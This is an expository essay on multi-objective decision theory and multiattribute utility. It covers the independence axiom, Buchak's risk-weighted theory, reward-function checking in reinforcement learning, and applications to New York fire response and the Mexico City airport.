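With two goals, we have to decide whether to average each goal over the possible outcomes and then combine the averages, or to combine the goals in each outcome and then average. Suppose an agent scores an outcome by multiplying its amounts of the two goals, and has to choose between a gamble with equal chances of (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a guaranteed (4, 4). If it averages first, the gamble becomes (5, 5) and scores 25, so the agent prefers it to the guaranteed option, which scores 16. If it combines first, both outcomes of the gamble score 0, so the gamble averages 0 and the agent prefers the guaranteed option.

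When the combination is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. For example, if the agent adds the two amounts, the gamble scores 10 and the sure option scores 8 in either order.

Both procedures have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and receives a separate reward for each goal. Suppose G is the list of total rewards from one run and u is the function that combines them. Then u(E[G]), which averages first, is called the scalarised expected return, and E[u(G)], which combines first, is called the expected scalarised return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when the agent will repeat the same policy many times and the rewards add up. It recommends combining first when each run stands alone, as when a patient will have a treatment only once and doesn't benefit from a good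 average over other patients.

We can check this advice on the product example. Suppose the agent takes the gamble n times, independently, and cares about the product of the average amounts of the two goals over all n runs. The expected product is 25(1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one run, 12.5 for two, about 16.7 for three and 24.75 for a hundred. The sure (4, 4) has a product of 16, so from three runs on, the gamble is better even if the agent combines first, as long as it treats the whole series as one outcome. Averaging first is a good approximation to combining first on a long series. For a single run, it values the gamble as if the agent would get a balance between the goals, which neither outcome provides.

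A single problem may call for both procedures. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances. A large dose in one day is harmful, and so is a moderate dose every day for a month or a year. They recommend combining first for the monthly total and averaging first for exposure over many months. For daily doses, they use a third procedure, which applies the harm function to each day separately.

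In a numerical example from Mertens and colleagues, harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker gets an average of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is safe on any one day but comes to 525 over 30 days. Another worker could take some of those days, but would get a dose of 28 on each. A scheduler who considers only daily doses, or only monthly doses, misses one of these dangers. Mertens and colleagues say that no existing method handles all the timescales together.

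### Independence and fairness

An agent that combines its goals into one score before averaging over chance satisfies the independence axiom, because it averages fixed scores for each outcome. An agent that averages each goal first can violate it. Under the product rule, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between getting (0, 10) for certain and tossing a fair coin between the two. But if it averages first, the coin toss becomes (5, 5) and scores 25, while the certain outcome scores 0.

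Bowling and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when an agent maximises one goal while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose an automated taxi should be as fast as possible, provided that its average safety score isn't negative. Plan A has a speed of 2 and a safety score of 0, and plan B has a speed of 5 and a safety score of −1. Plan A is better, since B breaks the limit. Now mix each plan equally with plan C, which has a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. The mixture of A and C has an average speed of 1, and the mixture of B and C has an average speed of 2.5 and an average safety score of 0. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with B is faster, so the preference has reversed. C's positive safety score offsets B's negative one in the average, even though the taxi follows only one of the two plans on any given trip.

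In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which violating independence seems right. Suppose we have one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It makes no difference which of them gets it, so by independence, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. The product rule also ranks the coin toss higher if we average before multiplying. Giving the good to one person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the coin toss gives each person half a good on average and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

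One reply is that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. If fairness matters, then "the first person gets the good after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "the first person gets the good because we picked them". Once we separate the two, independence no longer conflicts with Diamond's preference, but outcomes now include how they came about. The alternative is to let preferences depend on what might have happened. The economist Mark Machina illustrated this with a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to just giving the treat to the other child, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, which makes sense only because she takes into account that the losing child has already had a fair chance.

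Diamond's example depends on people having claims. If the two amounts are pay and free days, nobody is wronged when the job seeker gets one without the other, so fairness gives the job seeker no reason to toss a coin between two jobs they like equally.

### Allais's gambles and Buchak's theory

The choices Allais described are a more direct challenge because they involve one person and one goal. In the version Thoma discusses, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. As with the earlier ticket lotteries, no assignment of utilities fits both choices.

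Counting disappointment as part of an outcome can explain some apparent violations of independence, but the philosopher Michael Weber has argued that disappointment and regret can't explain Allais's choices this way. The explanation works well for Machina's example of someone who would like to go to Venice, and would normally rather watch a film about Venice than be bored at home. If they had a 99 percent chance of winning a trip to Venice and lost, they would rather be bored, because the film would remind them of what they had missed. A film with disappointment is a different outcome from a film without it, so this person doesn't violate independence.

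The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the choices as rational. In her view, an agent may care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes over the possibilities, as well as about how good each outcome is. Her theory adds a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight between 0 and 1. A gamble that yields y with probability p, and a worse outcome x otherwise, has the value

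u(x) + r(p)(u(y) − u(x)).

With more outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst one and add each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious and gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The sure million has a value of 1 and the alternative lottery has a value of 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the sure million. In the other choice, the 10 percent chance of $5 million has a value of 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and the 11 percent chance of $1 million has a value of 0.11² = 0.0121, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million. These are the choices Allais described. An agent with the same utilities that maximised expected utility would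 reject the sure million, because the alternative lottery has an expected utility of 1.09.

Savage and Broome reply that a reason for choosing one option over another has to come from the cases where the two lead to different results. If 100 tickets decide the prize, both options in the first choice pay $1 million on the same 89 tickets, so those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. Broome admits that this assumes reasons work separately in each possible case, which Buchak denies. Broome has a better argument if the question is only how to pursue given ends, because then every reason should come from what it would be like to get one of the outcomes. But the agent doesn't experience certainty in any one outcome, and Buchak thinks an agent can reasonably care about it anyway.

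Another reply is that agents like this get into trouble when they choose in stages. Suppose the agent learns whether its ticket is one of the 89 before it decides. If the ticket is one of the other 11, the agent must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. With the numbers above, the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, while the sure million is worth 1. So an agent that had planned to take the sure million would change its mind, and if it foresaw this, it would pay to avoid learning about its ticket.

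The agent could also make a plan and stick to it, and then it wouldn't need to pay anything. Edward McClennen defends a restricted version of this strategy. Peter Hammond's 1988 argument for expected utility, which McClennen restated more precisely, requires agents to treat the rest of a decision problem as a new problem, which rules the strategy out. Machina objects that this requirement is so close to independence that the argument is circular. I don't think the argument refutes Buchak, but it shows that her agents must either follow through on plans they no longer like or sometimes pay to avoid free information.

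Buchak's theory would change how we interpret the standard gamble. Her agent values a chance p of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, at r(p) rather than p. So if the job seeker has r(p) = p² and is indifferent between a sure 45 and a 70 percent chance of 60, the utility of 45 is 0.49 instead of 0.7.

### Mistakes in answering gamble questions

Even someone who accepts independence may violate it when answering questions about gambles. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80 percent of their subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by the same number can't change which option is better. Kahneman and Tversky called this attraction to sure things the certainty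 effect.

This is a problem for the standard gamble, which always compares a gamble with a sure outcome. If the job seeker finds certainty attractive in itself, they will demand too high a chance of 60 before giving up a sure 45, and we will overestimate the utility of 45. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed comparing two gambles instead, so that neither option is certain. If Buchak's theory is right, however, this change may not correct a mistake, because the attraction to certainty may be part of what the person reasonably wants.

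The answers can also depend on which number we ask the person to fill in. Suppose we ask what sure salary is as good as an even chance of 30 or 60, and the person says 40. This gives 40 a utility of 0.5. If we then ask what chance of 60, with 30 otherwise, is as good as a sure 40, a consistent person would say 50 percent. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker asked people pairs of questions like these in 1985 and found that the answers disagreed systematically. So it helps to ask about the same outcome in more than one way, and to let the person reconsider when the answers conflict.

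### Checking reward functions against human rankings

People who train reinforcement learning agents face the same problem when they write a reward function, which gives the agent a number for each step. The agent tries to maximise its average total reward, so the totals have to work as an expected-utility scale for whole sequences of events. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose checking this with a measure they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of sequences, or lotteries over sequences, and the coefficient measures how often the reward function ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

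In their example, a self-driving car gets a total of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the three sequences in the right order. But a lottery with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. Of the six pairs among these four options, the reward function ranks five correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Without the lottery, the coefficient would be 1.

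We can correct the scores with a standard gamble, in which success is the best outcome, a crash is the worst and staying parked is in between. The car would refuse a 10 percent risk of crashing if a crash scored anything below −90. But if people would stay parked unless the chance of a crash was below one in a million, a crash has to score about −10 million.

Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient in a simple grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They chose between pairs of reward functions, and picked the one that trained a better agent 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. However, the ranking they were trying to match came from the task's own performance measure, used as a substitute for an expert's judgement, and it covered only sequences that were certain to happen. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a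 reward function with the right ranking, but it didn't test whether the reward totals were right for gambles between sequences.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing, and one of the researchers acted as the expert, comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 percent if not. With only six people in one group and five in the other, the size of this difference is very uncertain. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, the coefficient reliably predicted which reward functions would produce preferred agents only once the set of comparisons was large enough.

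The follow-up also trains reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the smooth version becomes exact and the human answers contain no errors, the best reward functions are precisely those that rank every pair as the person does. If every pair consists of sure sequences, a crash total of −50 then fits the person's answers as well as one of −10 million, and only comparisons involving lotteries can distinguish them.

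## Trade-off weights and the shape of the combined utility

The standard gamble works for whole jobs as well as for pay alone. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) applies it to combinations of salary and vacation time, comparing each with a gamble on the best and worst combinations. With only three jobs to choose from, the job seeker can make three such comparisons and does not need trade-off weights.

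This gets tedious when there are many options. Ten levels of pay and ten of free days make 100 combinations, and five goals with ten levels each make 100,000. The questions are also hard to answer when the options differ in every respect. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of a computer buyer. The buyer can easily choose between a Dell and an Apple that are otherwise identical, but the choice is much harder if the Dell has a faster processor and a bigger screen, while the Apple has more memory, a larger hard drive and a lower price.

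Multiattribute utility theory reduces the work by building the combined utility from single-goal utilities and a few weights. Peter Fishburn developed much of the mathematics in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a practical method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The method works only if the agent's goals are independent of each other in certain ways. These conditions are needed in addition to the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries and applies even to an agent with one goal.

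### Utility independence

The utility of 0.7 for a salary of 45 thousand came from gambles on jobs with 30 free days. We can use this number for jobs with 10 or 40 free days only if the person would give the same answers for gambles on those jobs.

Pay is utility independent of free days if the person's preferences among lotteries over pay don't depend on the level at which free days are fixed. Someone who spends their free days on expensive travel might violate this condition. With 10 free days they would be content with 45 thousand, but with 40 they might take a bigger risk for 60 thousand.

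One goal can be utility independent of another without the reverse being true. Suppose a and b measure pay and free days, each running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the person's expected-utility scale is a + b² + ab. For any fixed b, this rises in a straight line with a, so an even gamble between 30 and 60 thousand is as good as a sure 45 thousand however many free days the person has. Pay is therefore utility independent of free days. Free days are not utility independent of pay, because an even gamble between 10 and 40 free days is as good as about 31 days when pay is at its lowest, and about 29 when pay is at its highest.

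In *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, Panchal shows how to check utility independence using the arrival times of two fire trucks. We fix the second truck's arrival at 6 minutes and ask what certain arrival time for the first truck is as good as an even chance of 1 or 5 minutes. Then we fix the second truck's arrival at 8 minutes and ask again. If the two answers differ, the first truck's time isn't utility independent of the second's. If they agree, we have some evidence that it is, though we have checked only one gamble at two arrival times for the second truck.

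### Finding the weights with gambles

Suppose pay and free days are each utility independent of the other. Let u₁ be the single-goal utility of pay, which rises from 0 at 30 thousand to 1 at 60 thousand. Let u₂ be the single-goal utility of free days, which rises from 0 at 10 days to 1 at 40 days. We give a job with 30 thousand and 10 days a combined utility of 0, and a job with 60 thousand and 40 days a combined utility of 1.

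The bank job is best on pay and worst on free days, so its combined utility is the trade-off weight of pay. To find this weight, we offer the person a choice between the bank job for certain and a gamble that gives the job that is best on both with probability p and the job that is worst on both otherwise. The weight is the value of p at which the person is indifferent. Suppose it is 0.6. The library job is worst on pay and best on free days, so the same method, applied to the library job, gives the trade-off weight of free days. Suppose this weight is 0.3.

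These two answers, together with u₁ and u₂, determine the combined utility of every other job. Among jobs that pay 30 thousand, utility rises from 0 with 10 free days to 0.3 with 40, so it equals 0.3u₂. Among jobs that pay 60 thousand, it rises from 0.6 to 1, so it equals 0.6 + 0.4u₂. We can use the same u₂ in both cases because free days are utility independent of pay. Because pay is utility independent of free days, a job with pay in between lies a fraction u₁ of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. This gives

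u = 0.3u₂ + u₁(0.6 + 0.4u₂ − 0.3u₂) = 0.6u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.1u₁u₂.

For the school job, u₁ is 0.7. If 30 free days have a single-goal utility of 0.8, the school's combined utility is 0.42 + 0.24 + 0.056 = 0.716. The person therefore ranks the school first, the bank second at 0.6 and the library third at 0.3.

With other answers, the same steps give u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the weights. The weights don't have to add up to one, but if they do, the last term disappears and the combined utility is a weighted sum.

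### The extra term and the test for a sum

In the job example, the term 0.1u₁u₂ makes each goal worth more when the other is well satisfied. Going from 10 to 40 free days adds 0.3 to the utility of a job that pays 30 thousand, but 0.4 if the job pays 60 thousand. Economists call goals like these complements. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.5, the last term would be −0.2u₁u₂ and the goals would be substitutes. Doing well on one would then make the other matter less.

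We can test for this with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the job that is best on both pay and free days or the job that is worst on both. The second gives an even chance of the bank or the library. Both gambles give an even chance of 30 or 60 thousand and an even chance of 10 or 40 free days, so they differ only in whether good pay comes with many free days. In the example, the first gamble is worth 0.5 and the second is worth (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, so the person prefers the first.

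Pay and free days are additively independent if the person's preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each level of pay and of each number of free days, and not on which levels occur together. Fishburn proved that the combined utility is a weighted sum if and only if this condition holds. When each goal is utility independent of the other, the comparison above is enough to test the condition, because only the size of the last term is in doubt. Otherwise we have to make the comparison at other levels of pay and free days too. The same test applies to sequences, with two points in time in place of two goals.

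The extra term may mean that free days are more enjoyable with money to spend, but attitudes to risk can produce the same term. Alice and Ben rank all baskets of fruit identically, but Ben's scale is the logarithm of Alice's product, which equals the logarithm of the number of apples plus the logarithm of the number of oranges. The even gamble on 1 of each fruit or 6 of each was worth 18.5 to Alice and about 1.8 to Ben. An even gamble on 1 apple and 6 oranges or 6 apples and 1 orange is worth only 6 to Alice, but still about 1.8 to Ben. Ben's goals are therefore additively independent and Alice's are not, although they would agree on every trade of one fruit for the other.

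A weighted sum that represents an agent's preferences among sure outcomes can still misrepresent its preferences among gambles. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, separate two bodies of theory for this reason. Conjoint measurement derives a sum from an agent's ranking of sure outcomes, and the result may not apply to risky choices. The theory of Fishburn, Keeney and Raiffa starts from preferences among lotteries, and its results apply to both sure outcomes and risky choices.

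### Three or more goals

More goals can interact in more ways, and a further condition, preferential independence, limits these interactions. Two goals are preferentially independent of the rest if the agent's preferences among combinations of those two don't depend on the levels at which the other goals are held fixed. For example, the number of free days the job seeker would give up for another thousand in pay must not depend on the length of the commute. This condition concerns only sure outcomes.

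Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states the main result for three or more goals. The combined utility is either additive or multiplicative if one goal is utility independent of all the others and each pair containing that goal is preferentially independent of the rest. Without preferential independence, the combined utility has the more general multilinear form, provided that every goal is utility independent of all the others together.

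| Form | Combined utility | Numbers to find for six goals, besides the single-goal utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … | 5 |
| Multiplicative | 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)… | 6 |
| Multilinear | a separate term for each goal and each combination of goals | 62 |

In the multiplicative form, we calculate the constant k from the weights by setting every utility to 1. Suppose that pay, free days and a short commute have weights of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.25. Then 1 + k must equal (1 + 0.28k)(1 + 0.25k)(1 + 0.25k), which is true when k is 1. A job with the best pay, the most free days and the worst commute has a utility of 1.28 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.6, which is 0.07 more than the sum of the weights for pay and free days.

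If the weights add up to less than one, k is positive and all the goals are complements. If they add up to more than one, k is between −1 and 0 and all the goals are substitutes. The multiplicative form therefore can't represent someone for whom pay and free days are complements while free days and a short commute are substitutes. The multilinear form can, because each pair of goals has its own coefficient, but the decision maker has to answer far more questions to set it up. With only two goals there is one pair, so the two forms are the same. The job seeker's utility 0.6u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.1u₁u₂, for example, equals 1.8[(1 + u₁/3)(1 + u₂/6) − 1].

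*An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions* (Sicherman, 1975) describes a compromise called nesting. We combine some of the goals into one utility, then treat the result as a single goal. This adds one constant for each nested group and lets the trade-off between a goal inside the group and one outside it depend on the other goals in the group. For instance, we could combine free days and commute into a measure of free time, then combine free time with pay.

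Sometimes none of the independence conditions hold. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. One solution is to describe the options differently, and Abbas's formula for the sandwich includes the ratio of peanut butter to jelly as a separate attribute. Panchal also suggests finding the utility of selected combinations directly and interpolating between them, or using the independence conditions only over the part of the range where they hold. Keeney thinks the additive and multiplicative forms are the practical choices for four or more goals, and that they may be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly.

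### Why a weight needs a range

A trade-off weight measures the value of going from the worst level of a goal to the best, so it depends on which levels we picked. It therefore can't express the common claim that one goal is more important than another, because that claim mentions no amounts.

Suppose another job seeker has an additive combined utility with weights of 0.6 for pay and 0.4 for free days, and both single-goal utilities are straight lines. Pay ranges from 30 to 60 thousand, so each extra thousand adds 0.6/30 = 0.02 to the combined utility. Free days range from 10 to 40, so each extra day adds 0.4/30, or about 0.013. The person would therefore give up as many as 1.5 free days for another thousand in pay.

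Now suppose that all the offers pay between 40 and 50 thousand. On the old scale, going from the worst pay to the best is worth 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and going from the fewest free days to the most is still worth 0.4. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 1/3 for pay and 2/3 for free days. Pay used to have the larger weight and now has the smaller one, but the person's preferences are the same. They would still give up 1.5 free days for another thousand.

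If the person kept the old weights with the new range, they would make bad choices. Consider one job that pays 50 thousand with 10 free days, and another that pays 40 thousand with 40 free days. With the correct weights, their utilities are 1/3 and 2/3, so the person should take the second job. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the utilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the person would take the first. They would give up 30 free days for 10 thousand, which by their own exchange rate is worth only 15 days.

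Any fixed range works, as long as we use it for both the weights and the single-goal utilities. A range that just covers the current offers keeps the questions realistic, but we have to recalculate the weights if a better offer arrives. For example, if another job pays 70 thousand, the range becomes 30 to 70 and the weight of pay rises from 0.6 to 2/3. A wider range avoids the recalculation, but the person then has to think about jobs that nobody has offered them.

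### Swing weighting

Swing weighting makes the ranges explicit when we ask about weights. The person imagines a job that is at the worst level on every goal, and chooses which goal they would most like to raise to its best level. This change, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then gives each of the other swings points in proportion to its value relative to the first, and we divide each number by the total to get the weights.

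The job seeker with weights of 0.6 for pay and 0.4 for free days would give 100 points to the swing in pay and about 67 to the swing in free days when pay ranges from 30 to 60 thousand and free days from 10 to 40. If pay ranged only from 40 to 50 thousand and the range of free days stayed the same, they would give 100 points to the swing in free days and 50 to the swing in pay. In both cases we get the right weights without correcting for the change in range.

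Swing weighting divides the points by their total, which forces the weights to add up to one. This is appropriate only if the combined utility is additive. The person with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 would give 100 points to pay and 50 to free days, so the method would produce weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and omit the extra term. The points are also judgements about strength of preference, which may not match the person's choices between gambles. If the weights are for risky decisions, it makes sense to check at least one of them with a gamble.

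### How people set weights

People adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in an experiment published in 1993. Gregory Fischer reported in 1995 that how much people adjust depends on how they are asked. Weights followed the range most closely when people stated how much of one goal they would give up for another, less closely with swing weighting, and least closely when people simply rated the importance of each goal.

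Adjusting a weight only partway can still leave a large error. When the pay range shrinks to 40–50 thousand, the job seeker should lower the weight of pay from 0.6 to 0.33. If they lower it only halfway, to about 0.47, their weights imply that another thousand in pay is worth about 2.6 free days, when they would give up only 1.5 for it.

How we divide up the goals also affects the weights. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt published experiments in 1988 in which people weighted the same goals in more or less detail. A goal tended to get more total weight when it was split into parts, whichever weighting method the experimenters used. In an additive combined utility, the weights of the parts should add up to the weight of the whole. But someone who starts by weighting every item on a list equally would give pay and free days a half each. If free days are then split into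 summer days and winter days, each of the three items gets a third, so free days get two thirds of the total weight.

This gives whoever draws up the list some influence over the result, even if they never suggest a weight. One precaution is to ask the person to weight both the whole goal and its parts, and to reconsider if the weights don't match. Splitting a goal can also lead to double counting. Abbas describes a house buyer who cares about the total cost of a house, which includes maintenance. If maintenance also appears as a separate goal, the buyer counts it twice, unless they care about low maintenance for its own sake.

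Gambles avoid some of these problems because the question includes both ends of every range. But the questions about the bank and library jobs each compare a sure job with a gamble, so an attraction to certainty will raise both weights. If someone whose true weights are 0.6 and 0.3 answers 0.65 and 0.4, the weights add up to 1.05, the last term becomes −0.05u₁u₂, and we conclude that pay and free days are substitutes when they are really complements. Comparing the gamble on best or worst with the gamble on the bank or the library is a better test, because neither option is certain.

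Some evidence suggests that people's answers can produce a useful combined utility. Keeney describes a 1965 study by Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers fitted a multilinear utility to each pilot's answers, then asked the pilot to choose one situation from each of forty pairs. They found that the fitted utilities matched the choices satisfactorily. Keeney also fitted a utility for a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. The nurse had no scientific training. This and similar cases led Keeney to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

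A stricter test is difficult because, as Winterfeldt and Fischer point out, checking the conditions fully would require people to rank complicated options consistently, and people turn to the theory because they can't do that. They defend simple weighted sums partly by arguing that a sum approximates many other forms well if more of each goal is always better or always worse. In the job example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 without the extra term give the school a utility of about 0.73 instead of 0.716, and the ranking of the three jobs stays the same.

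### Fire trucks in New York

In the early 1970s, the New York City Fire Department and the New York City Rand Institute wanted to know how much a minute of response time was worth. The standard response to an alarm was three engines and two ladder trucks. Keeney assessed a deputy fire chief's utility function over the five arrival times so that the department could compare policies such as moving equipment between areas.

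In Panchal's worked example, the utility of the first ladder's arrival time runs from 0 for an immediate arrival to −1 for an arrival after 20 minutes. The chief finds a sure 4.5 minutes as good as an even chance of 1 or 7 minutes. The gamble averages 4 minutes, so the chief would accept a slightly longer wait to avoid it. The chief's answer leads to the curve u₁ = 0.0998(1 − e^(0.12t)), where t is the time in minutes, and each further minute of delay lowers utility more than the one before.

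The weights came from trade-offs between sure outcomes instead of gambles. In one question, the first ladder arrives after 3 minutes and the second after 8. If the first took 4 minutes, how soon would the second have to arrive to make up for it? The answer was 5.7 minutes. A second question of this kind gave another equation, and solving the two together produced

u_L = 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂,

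where u₂ is the utility of the second ladder's arrival time and u_L is the utility of both ladders together. If the first ladder arrives at once, the longest delay to the second costs 0.19. If the first ladder takes 20 minutes, the same delay costs 0.34. The slower the first ladder, the more it matters that the second comes soon.

The three engines have a similar utility, u_E, and the overall utility nests the two groups:

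u = 0.24u_L + 0.16u_E − 0.6u_Lu_E.

Very late ladders lower utility by 0.24 if the engines are prompt, and very late engines lower it by 0.16 if the ladders are prompt. If both are very late, utility falls by 1, far more than the 0.40 you get by adding the separate losses. A weighted sum would miss most of what the chief cared about, which was not leaving a fire without any help.

The example also shows how easy it is to misread a weight. The chief's scale has its zero at the best outcome, so 0.24 is the loss from late ladders when the engines are prompt. If we add 1 to each utility so that the scales run from 0 to 1, the same preferences have weights of 0.84 for ladders and 0.76 for engines, and the last coefficient is still −0.6. The 0.84 is the gain from prompt ladders when the engines are very late. Both numbers are correct, but someone who saw only 0.24 would think ladders matter much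 less than someone who saw only 0.84.

Response time is a stand-in for the department's real goals of preventing deaths, injuries, property damage and anxiety. The chief's answers therefore depend on beliefs about how fires spread as well as on the value of those goals. If the chief misjudged how much damage a fire does between the third minute and the fourth, the weights would be wrong even if the chief was clear about what matters.

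### The Mexico City airport

The best-known application of the theory is a study of where to put Mexico City's air traffic. In 1971 the Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop the city's airports over the rest of the century. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville worked with the ministry on the study. The decision involved more than picking a site, because domestic, international and military flights could each use different airports and move at different times.

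*A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) lists six goals for an airport: low cost, safety, enough capacity, little noise, little social disruption and short access times. The analysts estimated the probabilities of each strategy's outcomes on each goal, and assessed a combined utility from the preferences of Mexico's Director of Airports. Keeney (1974) uses the airport to illustrate the multiplicative form. To check the conditions for this form and find the weights, the director had to consider only trade-offs between two goals at a time and lotteries over a single goal. With six goals, the general multilinear form would instead have needed 62 coefficients.

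The combined utility represented one official's preferences. Residents under the flight path might have given more weight to noise, and the families who would have to move might have given more to social disruption. The six goals also left out much that the government cared about, so the team built a second model of what the government should do next, which added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change the policy later.

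Raiffa recommended upgrading the existing airport before making an irrevocable commitment to a large new one at Zumpango, north of the city. This kept the option of building there if traffic grew enough to justify it. According to Keeney, the work greatly influenced the ministry's recommendation to the president, but its effect on the final decision was unclear.

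## Weighted sums from the Pareto principle, and what fixes the weights

Additive independence is one way to derive a weighted sum. John Harsanyi derived one differently in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he studied how a society's preferences should relate to those of its members. His theorem applies equally to a single agent, with the agent's goals in place of the members. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies it both to an artificial agent that serves several people and to one person with competing interests.

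### Harsanyi's theorem for one agent

The theorem has three conditions. For each goal, the ranking of lotteries by that goal alone satisfies the four axioms, so each goal has its own expected-utility scale. The agent's overall preferences also satisfy the axioms. And if two lotteries are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. This last condition is known as Pareto indifference. Harsanyi showed that the combined utility V of any lottery L is then

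V(L) = c + w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + …,

where u₁(L), u₂(L) and so on are the expected single-goal utilities of L, and c and the weights are constants.

We can see why with the job seeker's scales for pay and free days. The bank job scores (1, 0), the library job (0, 1), the job worst on both (0, 0) and the job best on both (1, 1). Suppose the combined utility is 0.6 for the bank, 0.3 for the library and 0 for the worst job. A lottery with a 50 percent chance of the bank, a 20 percent chance of the library and a 30 percent chance of the worst job has expected scores of (0.5, 0.2) and a combined utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. By Pareto indifference, any two lotteries with the same expected scores have the same combined utility, so every lottery with expected scores of (0.5, 0.2) has a combined utility of 0.36.

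This works for any pair of scores that adds up to one or less. If the scores add up to more, we first mix the lottery with the worst job. For example, an even gamble between the best and worst jobs scores (0.5, 0.5), and so does an even gamble between the bank and the library. The second gamble is worth 0.45, so the first must be too. The best job is therefore worth 0.9, the sum of the two weights. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* gives a different proof and points out that Harsanyi's own relied on unnecessary assumptions.

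In the previous section, however, the best job had a combined utility of 1, because pay and free days were complements. That job seeker prefers the first of these gambles to the second, and so satisfies all four axioms but not Pareto indifference. Under Pareto indifference, an agent comparing lotteries can't care which levels occur together, and Fishburn's condition of additive independence rules out the same thing. Pareto indifference looks harmless because we tend to think of sure outcomes, where it requires almost nothing, since two jobs with the same pay and the same free days are the same job. So Harsanyi's theorem gives someone who thinks their goals interact no independent reason to use a sum.

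### The sign of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A job seeker with the utility u₁ − u₂ satisfies it, but chooses the job with fewer free days when two jobs pay the same. Pitis chooses this weak condition so that an agent combining people's preferences can go against those of a sociopath. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe the same contrast for people who can't compare every pair of options. Negative weights are possible if the combined preferences must respect only shared indifference, but not if they must respect every shared preference.

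We can get positive weights by requiring the agent to prefer every Pareto improvement. Suppose two lotteries are equally good for pay, but one is better for free days. The agent must prefer that one, so free days must have a positive weight. This argument works only if there is such a pair of lotteries for each goal. If pay and free days always rose and fell together, we couldn't work out their separate weights from the agent's choices.

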